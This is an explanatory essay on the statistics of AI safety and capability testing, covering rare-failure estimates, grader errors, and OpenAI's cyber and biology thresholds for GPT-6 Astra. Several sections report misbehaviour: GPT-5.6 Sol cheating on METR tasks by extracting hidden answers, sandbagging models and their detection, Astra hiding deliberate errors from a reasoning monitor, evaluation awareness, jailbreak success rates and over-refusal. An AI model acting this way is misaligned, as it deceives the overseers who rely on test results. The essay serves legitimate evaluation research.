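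The extreme estimates were much less certain than the rest. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of edits, some of these estimates changed by almost as much as their own value, so the team trusts them only to roughly the right order of magnitude. A chain of edits can also stay near one type of reply and never reach another type that is just as rare.

Readability changes gradually, so small changes in it can guide the method's search. A grader that only labels replies "harmful" or "harmless" wouldn't show whether an edit had brought a reply closer to being harmful. Testers would need a graded score that tracks harm well, because a poor one would lead the search to the wrong replies. However, the basic method doesn't need the model's parameters, so outsiders could use it with a service that lets them continue a partly written reply.

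### Extrapolating from a series of altered models

Another method blends an unsafe version of the model with the original in varying proportions. At each token, the software combines the two models' scores before drawing the token. Testers measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often. They then plot the logarithm of the rate against the original model's share of the blend and extend the line to a share of 100% to estimate the original's rate.

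For example, if blends containing 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the original complied on 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of attempts, the line would give an estimate of 0.01 per cent for the original. Measuring each blend's rate would take at most a few thousand replies.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, and on a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They took requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which would get at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and did it better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the estimates separated risky requests from safe ones, so the method could score well even if every estimate were ten times too high or too low.

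The line may not stay straight. For example, if the original model had an extra safeguard that took effect only near the end of the series, its true failure rate would be lower than the forecast. The method can also miss failures that are more common in the original model than in the unsafe version, because adding more of the unsafe version wouldn't make them easier to see.

### Grader errors and rare failures

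All of these methods depend on a grader, and a small error rate that hardly matters for common behaviour can make an estimate of rare behaviour badly wrong. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and one is a real failure. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs will raise about 1,000 false flags. If it catches the real failure too, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, and the measured failure rate is about 1 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent.

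Subtracting the expected number of false flags would work only if the testers knew the grader's false-flag rate almost perfectly. If they knew only that it was between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, the uncertainty would be a hundred times as large as the true failure rate. To measure a 1 per cent false-flag rate with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, they would need about 100 million outputs they already knew to be harmless.

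Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors either. It estimates how often the original model produces replies that the grader would flag, whether or not the flags are right. Angell and colleagues accept that grader errors can affect their estimates. Comparing the estimates with a count of 10,000 replies can't reveal such errors if the same grader marked both sets.

Checking the flagged outputs again is more practical. If another grader made independent mistakes at the same 1 per cent rate, about ten false flags would remain for a person to read. But two language models may misread the same unusual replies, which would leave many more. People could still read all 1,000 flagged outputs from this test, but not the ten million that the original grader would flag in a billion.

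Missed failures, by contrast, make a clean result look stronger than it is. If a grader catches only half the harmful replies, 520 trials without a flag put the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies at 1.15 per cent, not 0.57 per cent. If the grader never detects a certain kind of harmful reply, clean trials put no limit on how often the model gives it, however many are run.

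## Errors that more trials do not remove

A grader that always misses one kind of harmful reply makes the same mistake on every trial, so more trials don't correct it. This is a systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time. Random error pushes some results up and others down, so most of it cancels out in an average. The equation for an observed score φ therefore needs another term, b, for the systematic error:

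φ = θ + b + ε

More trials shrink the average of ε towards zero but leave b as it was.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 60 per cent of attempts with good tools and instructions, but on only 40 per cent with the poor ones the testers give it. The testers flag the model if it succeeds on at least half of its trials. The table shows the 95 per cent Wilson interval for an observed rate of 40 per cent, and the chance of a false clearance with each set-up.

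| Trials | Interval around 40% | False clearance, poor set-up | False clearance, good set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 to 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 100 | 31 to 50% | 97% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 37 to 43% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Extra trials make a false clearance rarer with the good set-up but almost certain with the poor one. With the poor set-up, a small test at least leaves the testers unsure, because the interval includes the true rate of 60 per cent in about 83 per cent of ten-trial tests. With 100 trials, that falls to about 2 per cent.

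The typical size of the total error is

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate under test conditions and n is the number of trials. With b at 20 percentage points, the two parts are equal after only six trials, and from then on the systematic part is larger. If b were 2 points, that would take 600 trials.

### Weak elicitation

Testers rarely know how far a model's score falls short of its best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) created a case where the shortfall was known. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests than they could. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three ordinary models and missed one of the underperformers.

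The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored both underperforming models to their full level on that task. Training on a demonstration from a science exam also raised one of these models' scores at noughts and crosses by 41 per cent, to a perfect result. But the ordinary models sometimes improved after training too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

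Those improvements mean that some of the ordinary models' earlier scores had been too low without any deliberate cause. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing underperformance may be more practical than proving that it is deliberate. That suits a capability test, because a score that is too low is equally misleading whatever the cause. They also warn that models prepared to underperform for an exercise may be easier to restore than a model that deliberately underperforms without being set up to, and both of their underperformers came from the same base model.

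### Items and settings unlike real use

A test can also be too narrow. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short, repetitive, single messages in English. Real users have long conversations in many languages. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests and found that wording alone can matter a great deal.

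The software around the model also affects the result. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak method against Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. They varied the template that formats the conversation, the characters the attack could use and the precision of the model's parameters. The attack eventually succeeded on 71 per cent of requests with one set-up and 85 per cent with another. When they removed the system message, the standing instructions before a user's request, the success rate fell to 47 per cent.

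Some of the spread from 71 to 85 may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 42 to 58 per cent for a test of 150 prompts in which half the attacks succeed. Adding prompts would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't make the test's software more like the software that users have.

### Models that recognise a test

Unrealistic items create a further problem if a model can tell that they come from a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the model's internal activity in contexts about testing and contexts about real use, and used the average difference as a "probe". With it, they could score any new prompt by how closely the model's activity matched its activity in the testing contexts.

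Given one test prompt and one real prompt from a separate data set, the probe ranked them correctly about 82 per cent of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone was correct 58 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of safety-test prompts. It classified 37 per cent of one set as test-like, and 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the others.

These figures measure recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. The probe may also respond to style, since it tended to classify maths questions from real users as tests. In a separate experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a model answered 58.6 per cent of 1,000 questions on hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6 per cent when instructed to underperform. Adding a line suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83 per cent of the lost accuracy, which brings the score to about 51 per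 cent.

That 43-point drop is far larger than the random error on 1,000 questions, which is less than two points. A score of 15.6 per cent is also suspicious because guessing on four-option questions gives 25 per cent, and a model has to know some of the answers to avoid them that consistently. However, pushing the model's internal activity along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, so the signal the probe detects may accompany the underperformance without causing it.

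Nguyen and colleagues studied only one model, which is now old. METR (2026) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment. METR adds that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Graders that err in one direction

Random grading errors tend to even out over many items, but a grading rule that is too strict lowers every score. Gan and Isola (2026) measured this effect in *Neural Thickets* using GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They made 3,000 slightly altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B, selected the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. The vote scored 86.7 per cent on 1,319 problems.

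Part of the gain was real. On 12.3 per cent of the problems, the vote was right where the original model had been wrong. On another 19.0 per cent, the original model had also solved the problem, but the automatic checker had rejected its answer for its format. The standard error of a score on 1,319 problems is at most 1.4 points, so the checker's strictness affected the score far more than chance did. Repeating the test would have given the original model nearly the same low score each time.

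A grader can also pass work that should fail. If it checks only whether a program passes certain tests, it will accept a program that copies the expected output from a hidden file.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

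METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Under the usual scoring rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by about 24 or more, to nearly seven times the top of that interval. The interval does not reflect this difference because it describes only how much the result could vary by chance under one scoring rule.

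The choice also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that at 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

Each rule for scoring cheating measures something different. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, cheats in six, solves it honestly in one and fails in three. Its success rate is 10 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 25 per cent (one in four) if the testers exclude the attempts where it cheated. The 10 per cent figure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but it may understate ability, since the model might have solved the task if it hadn't found a shortcut. Testers who use the 25 per cent figure to estimate ability assume that the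 model would have done equally well on the excluded attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

METR considers none of the three results robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond its rivals'.

### Trials that share a cause

When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its long tasks. The cheating was therefore concentrated in certain tasks, probably because they had loopholes that the model found repeatedly. Ten successes through the same loophole reveal one flaw in the task, but provide little evidence of whether the model could do the work without cheating.

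The effect on the margin of error is easy to calculate. If any two trials have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed rate is

p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but ρ remains. With a rate of 50 per cent and ρ at 0.1, 100 trials give a standard error of 16.5 points, compared with 5 points if the trials were independent. Even a million trials would give 15.8 points. No number of trials can give the testers more information than 1/ρ independent trials would, which is ten here. For the same reason, Kaur's calculations for clean results hold only if the trials are independent.

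Whether an error is random or systematic can therefore depend on what the testers vary. If they use one version of the supporting software throughout, any effect it has on the score is the same in every trial, and averaging doesn't remove it. If they instead draw a new version for each batch from those that users have, the effect differs between batches and starts to average out. Changing the software version would not remove a loophole in the task, which would be present in every batch.

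### Rules that look like noise

A model may also follow a rule that the testers haven't noticed. Suppose it always refuses a certain request if the date in its system message falls on a weekend, and only then. Testers who spread their trials evenly over several weeks would see refusals about 29 per cent of the time and might call this noise. Sorting the results by day of the week would show that the model always refused on weekends and never on weekdays.

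The mistake would make their forecasts wrong. If refusals occurred at random 29 per cent of the time, five attempts would include at least one refusal 81 per cent of the time. Under the weekend rule, five attempts on the same day would include a refusal only if that day was a Saturday or Sunday, so the chance would still be 29 per cent. Testers who ran every trial on a Tuesday would never see a refusal, however many they ran.

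Both underperforming models in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues had rules of this kind. One underperformed on many tests, so training it on one task often improved its results on others. The other underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The auditors trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises, and concluded that it was an ordinary model.

Once testers know the trigger, they need few trials to confirm it. The exercise required each underperforming model to gain at least 10 points on 100 items when its trigger was present, with a statistically significant result on McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. If 12 items went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. Finding the trigger is much harder, so it helps to record everything that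 differs between trials, such as the date, the order of answer options and the tools' responses, and check whether any of it predicts the outcome.

### Adding noise to find hidden ability

Noise can itself help testers look for underperformance. Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add small random numbers to a model's parameters and repeat the test:

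1. They measure the unaltered model's accuracy.
2. They add random noise from a bell curve to the parameters and measure accuracy again.
3. They repeat this with larger amounts of noise.
4. They look for accuracy that rises above the starting level.

An ordinary model should get steadily worse as the noise damages what it has learned. Tice and colleagues found that underperforming models could improve instead. They argue that whatever holds the score down is more fragile than the underlying ability, so a moderate amount of noise breaks it and leaves much of the ability intact. They report this pattern across several model designs, sizes and kinds of underperformance. In one case, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters that had been underperforming without being told to.

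Noise can raise a model's accuracy just by making its answers random. A model that scores 10 per cent on four-option questions because it avoids the right answers would score 25 per cent if noise made its answers random. Only a rise to above 25 per cent points to knowledge that the test had missed. Random answers can't explain Mistral Large's return to full performance.

Later tests were less encouraging. After the auditors had finished, Taylor and colleagues tried a variant of the method on their two underperforming models. They calculated an improvement ratio, the highest accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. It averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was doing its best. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped heavily. In signal detection terms, the reported spreads of 0.116 and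 0.076 give a d′ of about 0.6. A tester who set the threshold halfway between the averages would be right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. For models that had simply been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

Choosing the highest accuracy also tends to select a lucky result. Suppose noise has no effect on a model that scores 50 per cent, and its results at five noise levels vary independently with a standard error of 5 points. The best of the five will average about 56 per cent, a ratio of 1.12 to the true score. Averaging over many noise seeds reduces this error, but Taylor and colleagues note that it becomes expensive when each trial is a long task with tools.

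In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise to a model's internal activity instead of its parameters. This clearly helped when Qwen2.5-7B was told to get simple arithmetic wrong, and helped moderately when the model also wrote out its reasoning. Roger then tested a harder case, a mathematics model that a developer had trained to underperform, on 32 problems. Noise brought no improvement at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the best of 100 noise patterns brought a small improvement, but picking the best of 100 on so few problems would produce some gain by luck alone. Roger calls the results so far "lukewarm" but still considers the approach promising.

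Gan and Isola found that noise often improves ordinary models, which raises a more basic difficulty. They tested 1,000 random alterations of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of alterations that raised accuracy grew with model size, though each alteration tended to help with some tasks and harm others. To check whether hidden underperformance could explain the gains, they used OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate underperformance. Selecting altered copies of this model and having them vote also improved performance substantially.

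The improvement may not come from changing the parameters. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adds a random number to each token's score, keeping the same numbers throughout a reply. This matched and sometimes exceeded the gains from changing the parameters. One possible explanation is that consistently favouring certain tokens puts more answers in the right format, which accounted for much of the gain on GSM8K.

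An improvement under noise is therefore a good reason to try harder at elicitation, but weak evidence that a model is hiding something. A model that doesn't improve could still be underperforming, as Roger's mathematics model was. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that outside testers usually can't use the method because it requires access to the model's parameters.

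### Whether randomness is a minor problem

These errors can be much larger than those caused by randomness. METR's choice of scoring rule could change its estimate by a factor of 24, while the sampling interval covered a factor of eight. The strict mathematics checker lowered one model's score by 19 points on a test with a standard error of at most 1.4 points. Paying for more trials of the same kind would not have fixed either problem.

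Testers can measure a systematic error only by comparing results, and every result contains random error. In the hacking example, ten trials with each set-up would give an average difference of 20 points, with a standard error of 22. The poor set-up would score higher about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need roughly 100 trials with each set-up. They need roughly 400 for a 10-point gap and 1,600 for a 5-point gap.

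Randomness can also make testers see systematic errors that don't exist. If they try ten prompts that all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, with 100 trials each, the best will seem about 8 points better than it is. They might conclude that their first prompt had been holding the model back. Running fresh trials with the winning prompt would correct the overestimate. Beyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in published research, where some key results that Guan and colleagues reported in 2024 would be inconclusive on the public data sets alone.

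The objection is therefore strongest for tests that can run many trials, and the reply is strongest for tests that can run only a few. With ten attempts on a simulated network, testers can't tell a 20-point elicitation gap from luck. With 2,000 trials available, they would do better to run 400 on each of five set-ups than to run all of them on one. The standard error of each result would be about 2.5 points instead of 1.1, which is still small enough to detect a 10-point gap that they would have missed by testing a single set-up.

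## How safety frameworks treat uncertain results

OpenAI had only a few days of test results on GPT-6 Astra when it announced, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Although OpenAI called the results preliminary, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

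### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Testers usually look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but a "cannot rule out" rule requires evidence that it hasn't. With a numerical test, they would flag the model whenever the interval around its score reached the threshold. If the threshold were 50 per cent, they would flag a model with 45 passes in 100, because its 95 per cent interval is 36 to 55 per cent. With 450 passes in 1,000, the interval would be 42 to 48 per cent and they could clear the model. The rule therefore creates a safety margin, or guard band, that widens as the measurement becomes less certain.

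OpenAI's version isn't based on such a calculation. The Critical threshold is described in words, and OpenAI didn't say how likely a crossing had to be before it would act. If tests are weak enough, a committee may be able to rule out very little, so its decision depends heavily on how much doubt its members consider reasonable.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level, so the early flag was correct by the company's judgement. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the same rule would raise a false alarm.

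### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the tests behind the September decision. The table includes two tests that OpenAI commissioned from Irregular.

| Test | Items | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 browser flaws, best of 5 attempts | 100% | not stated |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to reverse-engineer, best of 4 attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
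| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 long attacks, solved at least once | 9 | 6 |

OpenAI's written account gives no margins of error for these results and does not specify what score would count as Critical. Some of the margins would be wide. For example, 10 successes on 22 targets give an interval of 27 to 65 per cent. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the two models.

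Several of the scores also count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. On ExploitBench, a flaw earns full marks if any of five attempts gains full control. A model that gained full control on only 37 per cent of independent attempts would still average at least 90 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but that its average success rate was 59 per cent. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify whether to use the share of tasks solved at least once or the average success rate.

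The tests led by OpenAI's own experts came closest to the definition, which requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems without human help. The experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

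OpenAI describes only these two targets in detail. If they were the only targets, and a random sample of hardened systems, two successes out of two would be compatible with a success rate as low as 22 per cent. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. That sample is also small, and a model that could solve 35 per cent of such challenges would fail all seven about 5 per cent of the time.

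OpenAI therefore had to decide how much weight to give two detailed successes against Irregular's failures, and whether they amounted to "many". It judged that they were enough, taken with the other results. A stricter reader could have stayed at "cannot rule out", and the safeguards would have been much the same.

The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI rated Critical in November, included far larger counts. CNA reports that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. But researchers used the model as a tool, so these counts don't measure what it could do alone.

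### Treating a model as above the line

OpenAI "precautionarily" treats Astra as High in biology. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tested for this with four sets of questions about laboratory work. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated each score counting every refusal as a success.

| Test | Questions | Line | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
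|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the verdict depends on how refusals are counted. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. If refusals count as failures, the interval is 51 to 74 per cent, entirely below the line. If they count as successes, it is 80 to 95 per cent. Excluding them, as SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra, gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, with an interval of 73 to 94 per cent.

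Counting refusals as successes adds a margin of 27 percentage points on this test. This margin is based on OpenAI's count of refusals, whereas the doubt behind "cannot rule out" has no measured basis. It is the largest possible correction for refusals, because it assumes the model could have answered every refused question correctly. It doesn't account for chance, or for poor prompting on the questions the model answered.

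ProtocolQA was the only test on which Astra stayed below the line even when refusals counted as successes, and that result isn't clear either. If each question counts as one trial, the interval for the adjusted score runs from 36 to 55 per cent, which just includes the line at 54. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts per question, but the score can't come from one right-or-wrong attempt at each of the 108 questions, because 41.36 per cent of 108 isn't a whole number.

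The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI set three of them at the 80th percentile of expert scores, the score that 80 per cent of experts fall below. For TroubleshootingBench, it estimated that percentile from 12 experts. There is a 7 per cent chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 experts in such a group score below the true 80th percentile, which would make the threshold too low, and running the model more times wouldn't correct that.

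Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protections, ASL-3. The company hadn't concluded that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Such a precaution may lead a model to refuse legitimate users needlessly. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2.2 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1 per cent for Sol, although the High rating may not account for all of that increase.

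For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, the model predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would package. Its predictions correlated with the laboratory results at 0.528, and the threshold was 0.600. If the variants are independent, the confidence interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.57, so the choice of variants is unlikely to explain the gap.

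It is much less clear that 0.600 is the right threshold, which OpenAI calls preliminary and based on expert guidance. OpenAI says that setting thresholds for the other three tests is difficult and relies partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. One of these tests asked which animals' cells a coronavirus could enter. The better of two versions of Astra scored 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.75, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.75 and not at 0.45.

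### Early-warning lines

A developer can also set an alert below the level that matters, to leave time to prepare. Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets the alert thresholds for its tests below them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the first of these levels for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for this level, but Google DeepMind judged that it hadn't reached the level itself.

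The main purpose of an alert of this kind is usually to allow for progress between tests, although it resembles a guard band. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, required tests to give warning while a model was still at least a factor of six in effective training compute below the danger level. Anthropic based this margin on its plan to test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, not on the error of any test.

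A developer needs to set the alert threshold low enough to allow for both model progress and test error. Suppose the danger line is 50 per cent and scores could rise by 10 points before the next test. With 100 trials, the guard band for sampling error is about 8 points, so the alert threshold should be near 32 per cent. Weak elicitation would require an even lower threshold.

OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" also trigger a closer look rather than settle the result, but they aren't always far enough from a model's score to allow for chance. To test whether Astra could speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05 per cent), which OpenAI reported was below the threshold for High. The interval for similar bugs is 63 to 88 per cent. The written account doesn't give the threshold, but if it is between 78 and 88 per cent,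 the test can't show whether Astra's true success rate is above or below it.

Deliberate underperformance could cause a larger error. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, a 16-point loss that a guard band sized for sampling error wouldn't cover. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did this without instructions, but concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably.

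### A trial that fits both answers

Question-based biology tests are a proxy for whether a model helps a novice in a real laboratory, which is harder to determine. OpenAI says that laboratory studies could still change its precautionary rating. A randomised trial published in 2026 shows how hard it is to get a clear answer from such studies. It assigned 153 novices to laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 language models.

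Of the novices with a model, 5.2 per cent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without one. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the rates almost identical. If models had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

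A second analysis pooled the results on individual tasks, which more people completed. It estimated that help from a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with the models making novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

Whether this counts as "meaningful" help depends on the threshold chosen. The table treats the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

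| Uplift that counts as meaningful | Chance that the true uplift is higher |
|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 2 times | 13% |

People who agree on a line at 2 could still reach opposite verdicts from the same 13 per cent risk. Under the guard-band rule that weighs the harm of each error, someone who considers a false clearance four times as bad as a false alarm would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent and clear the models. Someone who considers it 19 times as bad would accept only 5 per cent and flag them. A headline that the trial found no significant difference would hide how much the verdict depends on this choice.

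More participants would narrow the interval. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, a trial of about 480 people would bring the top of the interval down to 2. But laboratory trials take months, and the models in this one were already out of date when the results appeared, so a larger trial would give a more precise answer about those older models.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a guard band. Companies that sign it must say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for limits and uncertainties in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, and for later gains in capability. The code also calls for rigorous, reproducible tests, but it doesn't set the size of the margin or a general number of trials. A company could therefore comply with a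 calculated margin or with one its experts consider prudent.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, is less specific. It recommends that organisations report measures of uncertainty with their test results, but leaves the level of acceptable risk up to them, so it has no rule for a result whose uncertainty range includes a threshold. OpenAI lists the NIST framework among the influences on its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties.

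The UK AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't certify them as safe, so it influences practice mostly by example. In 2025 its researchers released HiBayES, a statistical method for tests with few items, repeated trials and related groups of tasks. In the Astra system card, the institute estimates how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. It reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen similar problems in training, and says it had limited time for testing. It makes no claim about whether people can monitor Astra reliably overall.

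Legal duties may make companies define their thresholds more clearly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording in a framework makes a violation harder to prove.

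### The dispute over fixed lines

Supporters of fixed thresholds want developers to commit to them before knowing the test results. Gekker and colleagues consider a dispute during the design of a test far less harmful than one during the final assessment, when a release date may depend on the answer. They also prefer thresholds based on capability to those based on risk because they want to settle thresholds in advance.

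Existing frameworks leave a lot of room for such late disputes. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. In many frameworks, companies commit to important steps only "as appropriate". The study scored written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

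*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The same objection applies to the capability thresholds, because a promise to act when a model reaches a threshold means little if nobody has said how strong the evidence must be.

Critics of fixed thresholds reply that a company that commits to them early may be committing to a bad guess. OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, before it had models close to these levels. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Supporters of fixed thresholds could see this as a company changing its rules as a model reached them, while critics could see it as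 a company replacing rules that no longer fitted.

Changes to the tests raise the same suspicion. When refusals are counted as successes, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four High biology tests. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because scores may have reached their ceiling. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one of the remaining tests and below it on the other. There are good reasons to drop a test that no longer distinguishes between models, but outsiders need to see those reasons. Stelling and colleagues want developers to publish a record of changes, with a justification for each, so that people can tell whether a change strengthens or weakens the testing.

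Jackson and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that many thresholds rest only on capability scores or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual harm. Some frameworks include numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, sets a threshold at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. But another part of the same threshold is a "substantial chance" that a talented undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million, and Magic does not define what probability counts as substantial.

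They propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link has a probability. Suppose testers think there is a 70 per cent chance that a model can write scam emails as well as an expert. If it can, 12 per cent of recipients will fall for them, and if it can't, 5 per cent will. The expected rate is then

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9 per cent

If a new test raises the 70 per cent figure to 90 per cent, the estimate rises to 11.3 per cent. A borderline result changes the estimate slightly instead of reversing a verdict, and the calculation still shows doubt about the test.

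Supporters of capability lines can reply, with good reason, that somebody still has to decide whether 9.9 per cent is too high, so the line has only moved to the end of the calculation. The inputs also include the behaviour of attackers and victims, which is harder to measure than a model's score on a test. A developer who wanted a lower estimate could adjust one of many assumptions, and outsiders might not notice. Jackson and colleagues accept that these networks have important limitations but still want a numerical threshold at the end.

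A developer could report a full response curve, with success rates at each level of difficulty, instead of a one-word result. Readers could then apply their own threshold and see how close the model was to it. However, the developer would still have to decide whether to release the model, and publishing only a curve would not commit it to any particular action based on the results.

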